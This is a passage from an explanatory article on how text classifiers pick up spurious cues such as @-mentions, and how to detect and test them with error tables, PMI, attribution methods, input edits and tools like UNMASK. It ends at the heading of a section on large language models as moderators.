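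Single runs are still common. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used one fixed seed. Five runs per condition would reduce the 0.47 points to about 0.21, but would take roughly 83 hours on the graphics card that Yousefian Jazi and colleagues used.

### Do the four rows describe the same tweets?

The two rows without emoji names are inconsistent. Recall and accuracy are both higher after the deletion, so if the validation tweets were the same, the model found more of the positive class and made fewer errors. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of positive tweets labelled correctly. Both changes must raise F1, but it fell.

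A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why. Let s be the share of validation tweets in the positive class, P the precision and R the recall. The model misses s(1 − R) of all tweets. It labels sR/P of all tweets positive, and sR of those labels are right, so its false alarms make up sR/P − sR. Subtracting both kinds of error from 1 gives

Accuracy = 1 − s(1 − 2R + R/P),

and therefore

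s = (1 − Accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

The first row gives 0.2236 / 0.4400 = 0.508. All four are below.

| Mentions | Emojis as words | Implied share of the positive class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | No | 0.508 |
| Kept | Yes | 0.508 |
| Deleted | No | 0.476 |
| Deleted | Yes | 0.473 |

Rounding in the published figures can shift these shares by at most about 0.0002. The two rows with mentions agree to four decimal places, as expected if both models were tested on the same tweets. The rows without mentions differ from them by more than three points, and differ slightly from each other. So if precision and recall refer to the same gender throughout, the validation sets were different, and the gain can't be attributed to removing mentions alone. The paper also includes confusion matrices for the two runs with emoji names, which readers can use to check these shares.

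What happened is unknown. One possible explanation is that the data were reshuffled before each run, but with 10,000 validation tweets, two random quarters of the same data would typically differ by only 0.6 points. A three-point difference would be unremarkable only if the validation set had about 1,000 tweets.

Deleting mentions may also have left some tweets empty or identical to others ("Thank you @a" and "Thank you @b" both become "Thank you"), and the authors may have dropped those. Even if all the dropped tweets came from the same gender, the authors would have had to drop at least 6% of all tweets to move the share from 0.508 to 0.476, which seems like a lot.

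The cause could also be in the figures rather than the tweets. The accuracy and precision in a row may come from different training passes, or the table may contain typing errors. Switching which gender counts as positive wouldn't explain it, because that would turn 0.508 into 0.492. Averaging over both genders wouldn't explain the second row either, because average recall equals accuracy in a set that is half women and half men, and 0.8370 is far from 0.7807.

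The change in gender balance has little direct effect on accuracy, since the models without mentions did about equally well on both classes. Which tweets went missing matters more. Suppose that 6.7% of the validation tweets disappeared, the minimum the last row would require, and that the original model had classified 65% of them correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining tweets would be 79.0%, the same as the score after deletion, even with no change to the model. Recall would then have risen to about 0.87, but it actually fell, so this can't be the full explanation. Still, the example shows how easily a slightly different set of tweets can produce a one-point gain.

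The authors write that they altered "the same training dataset", which leaves unclear whether the validation tweets kept their mentions. The lower implied shares suggest that they changed those tweets too, because the validation set's share would otherwise have stayed at 0.508.

### The same 37 people in training and validation

The authors say they shuffled the tweets but don't mention grouping them by account. With only 37 accounts, nearly every validation tweet must therefore come from someone whose other tweets were in the training data, so a model can get the gender right by recognising the person.

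BERT could have reached its 78 to 79% by recognising individual celebrities, without learning anything about how women and men in general write. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) reports on a neural network that had to name the author of a tweet from 50 candidates. It was right 54.2% of the time with 50 training tweets per author and 76.1% with 1,000. A program that guessed the author this well and answered with that person's gender would be right about 77% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, because a wrong guess would still give the right gender about half the time. BERT's score is near the bottom of that range. In *The Trumpiest Trump?* (2019), a model that judged whether a tweet came from a particular well-known user was right about 90% of the time across 15 users, where guessing would give 50%. Neither result proves that BERT recognised the celebrities.

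Accuracy is probably lower on users who weren't in the training data. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, by Burger, Henderson and colleagues, kept each user's tweets in one part of the data, so none of its 18,424 test users appeared in training. Its classifier got the gender right from one tweet 66.5% of the time, against 54.3% for always answering "female". The comparison with 78% is rough because the classifier was an older kind of model and the tweets were in many languages.

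In *N-GrAM*, Basile, Dwyer and colleagues (2017) saw a similar difference with a single tool. The tool reached 79% on individual tweets when some authors were in both the training and test data, but only 64% when it classified 600 new authors from all their tweets together. A collection of tweets ought to be easier to classify than one. They say the first task was easier because of the shared authors, but it also had 100 times as many training examples.

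They also tried deleting handles with a simpler classifier that treated each author, with all their text, as one example. Accuracy on gender was 81.6% with all the text, 81.4% without handles and 66.1% with only handles. Handles therefore carry some information about the gender of people the classifier has never seen, but they add almost nothing to the remaining words. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 0.2 points here, whereas it raised the score in the celebrity experiment.

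A classifier can score well even when the training and test data share no authors. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) split Reddit posts by author and still reached an F1 of 89% at telling posts in anxiety forums from posts in general ones. People in the anxiety group had typically written one or two posts each, and the classifier used just 13 features, such as the number of first-person pronouns, so it had little opportunity to recognise individuals. A dataset of 37 celebrities with up to 4,000 tweets each gives a classifier much more opportunity to do so.

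Testing on the same authors used in training may or may not be a flaw, depending on how the classifier will be used. A system that protects known accounts from hackers may legitimately learn how their owners write, including whom they mention. It would do better to check directly whether the owner wrote the tweet, though, because a gender check can't catch an intruder of the same gender. A marketing firm that wants to guess the gender of strangers needs a classifier tested on authors who weren't in the training data.

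An author-disjoint version of the experiment would be feasible even with 37 accounts. *Understanding Lexical Biases when Identifying Gang-related Social Media Communications* (2023) describes training a model on all the accounts of interest but one and testing it on the one left out. A variant that needs less computation would hold out about five women and four men in each of four rotations, and run each rotation with and without mentions. The eight runs would take about 33 hours of training.

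The drop from 78% would indicate how much of the score came from features specific to these people. If a handle, such as her producer's account, helps because it identifies a particular singer, deleting it should lower accuracy in the shuffled split but hardly at all in the author-disjoint one. If women and men in general mention different accounts, deleting mentions should lower accuracy in both.

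Thirty-seven people are still too few to detect an effect of one point. If accuracy varied between accounts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 37 accounts would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Comparing the two models account by account would help, and so would using more accounts. These could come from *Celebrity Profiling*, in which Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast linked 71,706 verified Twitter accounts to Wikidata entries, which presumably record gender for most of them.

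After reading mislabelled tweets, Yousefian Jazi and colleagues reasonably hypothesized that their model relies on mentions. They then retrained it without mentions, but the two models learned from different inputs and were apparently tested on different tweets, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the first model relies on mentions. Even if the retrained model were clearly better, the improvement would have several possible explanations. They didn't report changing the handles in the first model's input to see whether its predictions changed.

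## How do error inspection and token highlighting reveal a suspect cue?

Yousefian Jazi and colleagues began to suspect @-mentions while reading tweets that their model had mislabelled. Reading errors is an easy way to find a suspect cue, but it can't show that mentions are unusually common among the errors. If 70 of 100 mislabelled tweets contain a mention, that is suspicious when 30% of all tweets contain one, but not when 70% do.

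People also tend to read few errors and to classify them inconsistently. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that examined errors by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's errors. When Wu and colleagues gave experts a published description of an error type and asked them to find the matching errors, the experts selected anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

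Wu and colleagues' main example is a model that answers questions about a passage. Four of their ten participants believed that the model often chose a distractor, such as the name of another composer when the question asked who had written a theme tune. This explanation fits 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. But on average, distractors made almost no difference to accuracy. The model got 80% of answers exactly right when the answer was a name, date or similar item, and 79% when the passage also contained a possible distractor. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen name with "#" in each of the 192 cases. The model switched to the right answer in 48% of them, so the distractor had caused only about half of the errors it seemed to explain.

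### Error rates by cue and label

A more careful inspection includes the correct predictions:

1. Write an exact rule for the cue, such as "contains @ followed by a letter".
2. Sort the test posts by whether they contain the cue and by their true label.
3. Calculate the error rate in each of the four groups.
4. Read a random sample of errors and correct predictions from each group.

A program can apply a rule about @-mentions to the whole test set, so sampling is needed only for the examples that people read. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), a guide for people who study text-generating systems, recommends using examples that nobody examined during development and annotators who aren't the study's authors. According to the guide, random selection gives the least biased picture, though picking hard cases can be more efficient.

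In the first section's example, all 45 harmless posts that the invented abuse classifier wrongly flagged contained a mention. With the 20 abusive posts it missed, the full table might look like this:

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | Abusive posts | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a mention | 150 | 45 (30%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Without a mention | 750 | 0 (0%) | 40 | 17 (42.5%) |

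Here 29% of the posts with a mention are abusive, compared with 5% of those without one. The first cell to check is harmless posts with a mention, where relying on the cue would give the wrong label. Wang and Culotta call such posts the minority group.

Among the abusive posts, by contrast, errors are far rarer when there is a mention. This suggests that mentions act as a cue that pushes predictions towards "abusive", which produces more errors on harmless posts and fewer on abusive ones. If posts with mentions were just harder to classify, perhaps because many are replies that can be hard to understand without the post they answer, there would normally be more errors for both labels.

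The table still doesn't prove that the model uses the @ sign. Friends who mention each other may also swear at each other, and a model that reacted only to the swearing could produce the same numbers. The decisive cell, which covers posts whose label contradicts the cue, is also often small. If a handle occurs in 100 test posts and 90 of them have the label it suggests, only ten are left to check. Three errors in ten posts are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 65%.

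Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, produced the pattern on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on film reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. They then tested the model on reviews with the original actor's name and with each planted name in its place:

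| Accuracy on | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Each name raised accuracy on one label and lowered it on the other. Because the rest of the review stayed the same, the name must have caused the difference. You can't establish this from a table made from an ordinary test set.

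### Counting tokens and labels

Someone who doesn't yet have a suspect can search the training data for tokens that occur unusually often with one label. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, define as

PMI(token, label) = log [p(token, label) / (p(token) × p(label))].

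The numerator is the share of posts that have both the token and the label. The denominator is the share expected if the two were unrelated. Suppose the abuse classifier's training data has the same proportions as the table above, so that 21% of posts contain a mention, 10% are abusive and 6% are both. The PMI is then log(0.06 / (0.21 × 0.10)) = log 2.86, which is 1.05 with natural logarithms. Mentions and abuse occur together almost three times as often as they would by chance.

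PMI exaggerates the importance of rare tokens. In data with two equally common labels, a handle that occurs in just three posts, all labelled A, gets the highest possible value, log 2 = 0.69. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to each count. The handle's counts rise from 3 and 0 to 103 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.01. A handle with 900 posts in A and 100 in B still has a PMI of about 0.51.

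They applied this to sentences that crowd workers wrote to follow from, contradict or leave open a photo caption. "Nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, as one might expect, but so was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, did the same for hate speech using BERT's word pieces. On Twitter, "rt" ranked third and the placeholder for user names ranked fifth.

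PMI describes only the data, so it can't show whether a model uses a token. In Ravuru and Srivastava's work, one pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither of their models used it. That pattern would still have ranked high on a list sorted by PMI.

### Scoring the tokens in a post

Feature attribution scores how much each token in a post contributed to a trained model's prediction. Many versions use gradients. Each token enters BERT as a vector of 768 numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly a label's score would change if each number changed slightly. Attribution leaves the model fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust it.

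This gives 768 numbers per token, which must be combined into one score. One option is their average, which can be positive or negative, so it seems to show which label the token favours. Another is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures only size. The choice matters because positive and negative numbers cancel out in an average. If a token had two numbers, 3 and −3, its average would be zero and its L2 norm about 4.2.

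Gradients can also be close to zero when the model is very sure of its answer, even for the token that made it sure. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline b without information, for example a text in which a mask token replaces every word. The method moves in m small steps from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. For token i and a model score f, that is

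score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m.

LIME, another popular method, masks many random subsets of the tokens and records the model's predictions. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, which gives every token a weight without needing gradients.

Adding up the rankings over a set of posts helps find cues that affect many of them, because those tokens keep appearing near the top. A high score doesn't make a token spurious, though. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models more robust, uses integrated gradients to pick the highest-scoring tokens in each text and treats them all as shortcuts. This would include "wonderful" in a positive review, even though the word expresses the sentiment.

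In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) added two checks to token scoring. They kept the tokens that scored high in one dataset but not in another for the same task, then replaced each with similar words to see whether the model's accuracy changed. In film reviews, none of the ten highest-scoring tokens was a shortcut before the checks, but four of the top ten were afterward.

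### Tracing a prediction to the training posts

Instance attribution estimates which training examples most influenced a prediction. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if one training post counted slightly more during training. This takes a lot of computation for a whole training set, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues used approximations that need less. One finds the training posts that the model represents most similarly to the test post.

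Reading those posts can reveal where a mistake came from, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of attribution into training-feature attribution. This method scores each training post's influence on a prediction, then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the post's tokens to highlight the ones that made it influential. In their example, a model wrongly labels "yo! that's sick" toxic, and the method highlights the exclamation mark in the training post "shut up!".

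To look for a cue across many predictions, they took the most and least influential training posts for each test post, picked the top token from each, and counted which tokens came up most often. In another version, they trained a simple classifier to tell the most influential posts from the least influential and examined its word weights. They always finished by altering the suspected token in the input and checking whether predictions changed.

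They first tried this on a known cue. Some film reviews include a rating such as 8/10. When they inverted the rating in 100 test reviews, a BERT model trained on 5,000 reviews changed its prediction for 34% of them. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 78% of these reviews. The combined methods ranked one that high for 48% to 99%, depending on the variant, so combining methods didn't always help. All 100 reviews contained a rating, which made the cue much easier to find than it would be in ordinary data.

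### The @ sign in hate-speech tweets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then searched for unknown cues in Davidson and colleagues' collection of about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Because earlier work had found that hate-speech classifiers tend to rate African-American English as more toxic, they wanted to know which tokens might contribute to such errors. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 of the tweets and tested it on 2,000.

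The researchers found nothing unusual when they read the most influential training tweets. They then combined the token scores for misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a list of hateful terms. Feature attribution ranked ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&" highest, while training-feature attribution gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Both lists included "@". They report that PMI also ranked "is", ".", "trash" and "the" highly, but they don't mention "@" in the PMI results.

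To check the suspects, they replaced each one with a mask token in tweets that contained it, and counted how many predictions changed:

| Masked token | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- |
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| is | 12.5% |
| . | 12.1% |
| : | 11.1% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| & | 7.1% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

Masking the @ sign changed almost six times as many predictions as masking a random token. This is direct evidence that the model used the @ sign, and it doesn't depend on the attribution scores being right. But about nine in ten tweets with an @ kept their predicted label after masking, and masking "the" had a larger effect. The lists came only from misclassified tweets, so they may have overrepresented very common tokens, as reading only errors does.

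The table also has no counts, so a figure like 33.3% could come from very few tweets. It doesn't show whether masking the @ sign made the classifier rate tweets as more or less toxic, or whether the new predictions were more often correct. "White" and "trash" are at least partly content, so a classifier that reacts to them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether highlighting helps people. They planted cues in film reviews (neutral adjectives such as "cinematic", common first names, or pronouns) and trained a model on those reviews. Nine graduate students in language processing or machine learning each completed three tasks, with a different attribution method and type of cue in each. In every task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could test the model on their own texts.

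| Method | Cue found | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance attribution | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most participants gave up early when they had only the influential training reviews. The combined method did best, but participants using it still found fewer than half of the cues. With only nine participants, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain, and people using the combined method also spent more time and tried more texts. The study aimed to explain particular mistakes, so it didn't include PMI. A simple count would probably have worked well for finding the cues, at least the adjectives, which the researchers had inserted into nearly every positive training review.

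All these methods depend on which posts one chooses to explain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach. If the set contains no harmless tweets that mention a suspect account, its errors cannot point to that account.

### How reliable are the highlights?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier in which "eastwood" has the highest score under one method and the lowest under two others. A developer checking whether the model relied on celebrities' names could find support for either answer.

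To learn which token-highlighting methods to trust, researchers planted artificial tokens that determined the label in part of the training data. The resulting models were almost 100% accurate on test texts with these tokens, while models trained without them did no better than chance. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important to the resulting models' predictions, so a good method should rank them first.

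For BERT, ranking tokens by the L2 norm of their gradients put 87% to 100% of the planted tokens at the top, depending on the dataset and the type of cue. Ranking them by the average of their gradients put only 34% to 46% there. Integrated gradients ranged from 10% to 99%, depending largely on the baseline and the cue. No method was best everywhere, and on an older type of network, the L2 norm found only about half of the two-token cues.

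Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages because they wanted scores that could be positive or negative. Bastings and colleagues consider averages a poor choice for BERT and blame them for the low success rate, 12% to 13%, that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported for finding single planted tokens in film reviews. The lists of suspicious tokens from the tweets may therefore be incomplete, but the masking results are still valid.

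Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the advice more specific, but the problem remains. Eshuijs and colleagues checked how well different methods could distinguish the actors' names they had planted from random names. LIME and a new method both did better than integrated gradients. The new method traces the output of individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. They tested only names in film reviews.

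*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on a hate-speech dataset, integrated gradients often focus on a few openly toxic words and overlook less obvious tokens that matter in context. A handle could easily be one of those overlooked tokens, since it may determine a tweet's predicted label even when an insult gets most of the attribution score. In sentiment examples from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), several methods highlighted isolated words such as "positive" and missed the phrase that made the review negative.

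Scores can also change between versions of a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the tokens of ten sentences by how much attention they received in ten variants of a model. For 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order changed in more than a tenth of the comparisons. For variants produced by fine-tuning, the figure was 14.5%, which the paper describes as preliminary evidence. The paper measures attention, which isn't the same as a gradient score.

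The largest recent test on hate speech is more encouraging. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of attribution on five language models, including BERT. They measured how much predictions changed when they swapped words for one race, gender or religion with words for another. Occlusion, which removes a token and records the change in the output, and variants that used L2 norms were good at identifying the predictions that depended on these words. Variants that used averages were considerably worse.

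For one model, 4,000 predictions were split in half by the L2 score of their identity words. Swapping those words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 points in the other. Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked less well.

The scores were much less useful for choosing between models. Swapping the words in a validation set and measuring the change directly identified the fairest model more reliably than any of the methods, and often took less computation. To find out whether a classifier trained without handles relies on mentions less than one trained with them, it is therefore better to change the handles in the input than to compare highlights.

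## How can one test whether the model uses the cue?

One can test whether a model relies on a handle by changing only the handle in a post and running the same trained model on both versions. A fine-tuned BERT normally gives identical text the same score, so any difference comes from the edit. Removing or masking a token in the trained model's input is called a test-time ablation. Retraining without mentions, as Yousefian Jazi and colleagues did, doesn't test whether the original model uses the handle, because it produces a second model that may rely on other things.

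The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when the input changes in a stated way. It can miss much of a cue's influence because it counts only changes in the predicted label. For example, the handle in the earlier calculation contributes odds of 9 to 1 in favour of label A. If a post's other words favour B by 4 to 1, deleting the handle lowers the probability of A from 69% to 20%, and the prediction flips. If the other words favour A by 4 to 1, the probability falls from 97% to 80% and the prediction stays the same, even though the handle contributed just as much to the odds.

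The change in probability is therefore also worth recording, or the change in log-odds, which fall by log 9 = 2.2 in both posts. The direction of the flips also matters. If 5% of posts flip to "abusive" and another 5% to "harmless", the flip rate is 10%, but the classifier flags as many posts as before.

### Deleting, masking, swapping and inserting

Deleting "@johanson" removes the @ sign, the name fragments and the link to one account together, so a changed prediction doesn't show which of them mattered. Deletion also shortens the post and can make it ungrammatical, as when "I blame @johanson for this" becomes "I blame for this". Removing a handle from the start of a tweet usually leaves an ordinary-looking tweet. But if nearly all the training posts contained a mention, even a grammatical post without one is unlike the training data, so the model's score for it is less reliable.

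Masking keeps the handle's place in the sentence. BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, but ordinary fine-tuning data contain no masks. The classifier therefore never learned to score posts that contain them, and a prediction may change just because a mask is present. A mask can also hide too little. BERT can probably predict from a preceding "RT" that the masked text is a handle, and masking only the "@", as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did, leaves "johan" and "##son" in the input.

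Replacing @johanson with @maria_lopez keeps a mention in the same place, so any change in the prediction must come from the name or the account. The swap can't show whether the model reacts to the mere presence of a mention, since both versions have one. The result also depends on the replacement. If both handles accompany abuse in the training data, swapping them may change nothing even though the model relies heavily on each. In a gender classifier, this swap also replaces a man's name with a woman's, which could itself change the prediction. Averaging over many replacement handles reduces both problems.

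Inserting a handle into posts that had none shows whether the handle is enough to change a prediction, whereas deleting one shows whether the prediction depended on it. One can insert even a very rare handle into thousands of posts, which makes up for the shortage of real examples. However, the edited posts are less realistic. A referee's handle probably never appeared in a post about baking in the training data, and a handle at the start turns a general remark into a reply to somebody.

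### Separating the handle from the disturbance

Each of these edits disturbs the post in some way, so a change in the prediction needs a comparison. Suppose a classifier scores several hundred tweets that begin with @johanson, in four versions, with these invented averages:

| Version | Example | Average probability of "abusive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | @johanson that was never a penalty | 62% |
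| Handle unseen in training | @kveldrup that was never a penalty | 45% |
| Neutral word in the same position | well that was never a penalty | 41% |
| Handle deleted | that was never a penalty | 40% |

Deleting the handle lowers the probability by 22 points. Replacing it with an unseen handle lowers the probability by 17, so that part of the effect comes from this account or its name. Using a neutral word instead lowers it by another 4, which suggests that the model also reacts slightly to mentions in general. The last point comes from having any word there at all. The model therefore reacts mostly to this one account, but the deletion test alone could suggest that it penalises everyone who mentions any account.

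The reliability of the split depends on the replacements. An invented handle breaks into fragments that may have their own associations, and few words are neutral to every model. In the hate-speech tweets that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested, masking "the" changed more predictions than masking "@". Using several unseen handles and several neutral words is therefore safer than using one of each.

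A useful control for deleting or masking a handle is to apply the same edit to a randomly chosen part of each post and compare how often the prediction flips. The two edits should be the same size, so if the handle consists of three fragments, the control should edit three neighbouring fragments elsewhere. Some random edits will hit content, such as "never" in the example, and reverse what the post says. Flipping more predictions than random edits do is therefore a fairly high bar, and a handle may still matter if editing it flips fewer.

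### Random handles in airline tweets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early test of this kind, adapting software-testing methods to language models. In an "invariance test", one changes each post in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer and counts how often the model's answer changes. The posts need no labels, because the test only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

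They ran such tests on tweets to airlines, using sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa. One test added randomly generated links and handles, for example "@pi9QDK" at the end of "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme." They counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so the plain flip rates may have been higher. The table sets that test beside three others, with failure rates in percent:

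| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add random links and handles | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Exchange one neutral word for another | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The second row can serve as a rough control. Amazon's service failed twice as often with random links and handles as with neutral words, but the other four systems failed about equally often with both, or less often with the links and handles. The rates in the first row are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 tweets per test. If so, each rate has a standard error of one to two points, and the difference between BERT's 11.4% and 10.2% could be sampling error.

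The rows are not perfectly comparable. *CheckList*, the software that Ribeiro and colleagues released, groups a text and all its altered versions into one test case. If one failing version is enough to fail the case, a test with more versions per tweet will have a higher failure rate.

BERT and RoBERTa had learned sentiment from film reviews, and the added handles were random strings, so neither model can have learned from its training labels that "@pi9QDK" goes with complaints. Their failures therefore show sensitivity to irrelevant tokens, not a learned link between a handle and a label. Some of this sensitivity may come from how Ribeiro and colleagues obtained a neutral label. The two models had only the labels "positive" and "negative", so they counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral. A small change in probability across either threshold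 changed the label.

The commercial results date from November 2019, with similar ones in April 2020, and are weak evidence about what those companies offer now. One would test for a learned link between handles and labels by fine-tuning a model on tweets, inserting handles that accompanied one label in its training data, and comparing their effect on predictions with that of unseen handles.

### Automating the search and the test

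Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole sequence, from finding suspected cues to testing the model on edited text. In their method, UNMASK, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first reads training texts in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes up to five surface patterns per batch and writes each as a rule, a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. For the sentence-pair task described earlier, this produced 625 candidate rules, and 172 were left after UNMASK discarded faulty rules and duplicates.

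A rule for "contains a handle" would be easy to write in this format:

`re.search(r'(?<!\w)@\w+', text) is not None`

This matches an @ sign followed by a letter, digit or underscore, and the part in brackets makes it skip e-mail addresses. A rule for one account has to account for punctuation. If the code splits a retweet at its spaces, it gets "@johanson:" with the colon attached, which doesn't match "@johanson". Ravuru and Srivastava report neither kind of rule, and none of the collections they searched for patterns consists of tweets.

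The next stage runs each rule on 5,000 training texts and counts how many texts with each label match it. In the previous section's invented abuse data, 60 of the 100 abusive posts and 150 of the 900 harmless ones contained a mention. The odds of a mention are 60 to 40 among abusive posts and 150 to 750 among harmless ones, so the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if mentions and labels were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same.

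With hundreds of rules and several labels, some rules would pass by luck. UNMASK therefore adjusts the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the rules that pass should be false discoveries. A rule has to pass on 70% of the texts and again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. UNMASK then keeps ten of the passing rules that score well on odds ratio, coverage and precision and don't largely duplicate one another.

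This stage is the first to use the trained model. UNMASK takes texts that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern suggests, and checks whether the model predicts the suggested label for them more often than for texts without the pattern. This check is similar to the table of error rates in the previous section. All ten sentence-pair patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, including several that the next stage didn't confirm.

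In that next stage, GPT-4o edits texts as little as possible so that the rule becomes false but the right label stays the same. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the old label. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A human reviewer who examined 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the right label. UNMASK then calculates, for each pair j,

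Δpⱼ = p(suggested label | edited textⱼ) − p(suggested label | original textⱼ),

and applies a paired t-test to the n differences, where s is their standard deviation:

t = mean(Δp) / (s / √n).

It counts the model as using the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level. The results mentioned earlier, nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, were the same in all three training runs of each model. Removing shared words from the two sentences lowered the probability that one implies the other by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the rule measured overlap.

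The pattern with an odds ratio of ten failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words did (7.9 points), but the test had only 27 pairs for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time, yet they still lean towards the view that the models really don't use the pattern. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would take roughly 120 pairs. Tests of rare handles would often have too few pairs as well.

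Another limitation is that GPT-4o removes all the patterns in a text together, so the measured shift is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. An edit also can't hold everything else in the text fixed, which matters most when the pattern carries meaning. This may explain why the test confirmed none of the film-review patterns, which were lists of words such as "superb" and "crap". The edits had to keep the reviewer's verdict, and the average shifts in the two collections were only 0.26 and 0.67 points. Handles in sentiment data are less of a problem because a program can usually swap them without changing the opinion.

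### Retraining on the discovered groups

UNMASK also uses its rules to reduce a model's reliance on the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites that crowd workers rated for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected included identity terms such as "black" or "muslim". Others covered insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". When GPT-4o edited the comments to remove patterns together, the results confirmed that both models used all ten. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points. A toxicity classifier can reasonably rely on insults, so someone still has to judge whether the model should use a confirmed pattern.

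For each confirmed pattern, UNMASK draws equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with the pattern and without it. A technique called Deep Feature Reweighting then retrains only the model's final layer on this balanced set and leaves the rest as it was. The researchers divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy:

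| | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Reweighting with UNMASK's groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |

Earlier work with human-assigned identity labels had reached 70.1% with BERT, so the automatic rules were at least as good here. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Most of the benefit came from finding good patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from the ten tokens with the highest PMI, all of them insults, BERT's worst-group score was only 64.8%. The editing test added little. It led them to drop one pattern, interjections, because having GPT-4o remove only interjections had no significant effect on BERT. Dropping the pattern raised the worst-group score from 70.7% to 71.8%, a smaller change than the typical variation between training runs.

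Reducing a model's reliance on a pattern didn't always improve its predictions. On sentence pairs, reweighting shrank the shifts in BERT's probabilities by 62%, but accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by 3.4 points. The model also did no better on HANS, a test set designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails. Another method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. It pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the patterns, so that the main model benefits less from learning them, and it gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. On CivilComments, this method was less effective than reweighting, so the best method for one shortcut may work poorly for another.

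### Large language models as moderators

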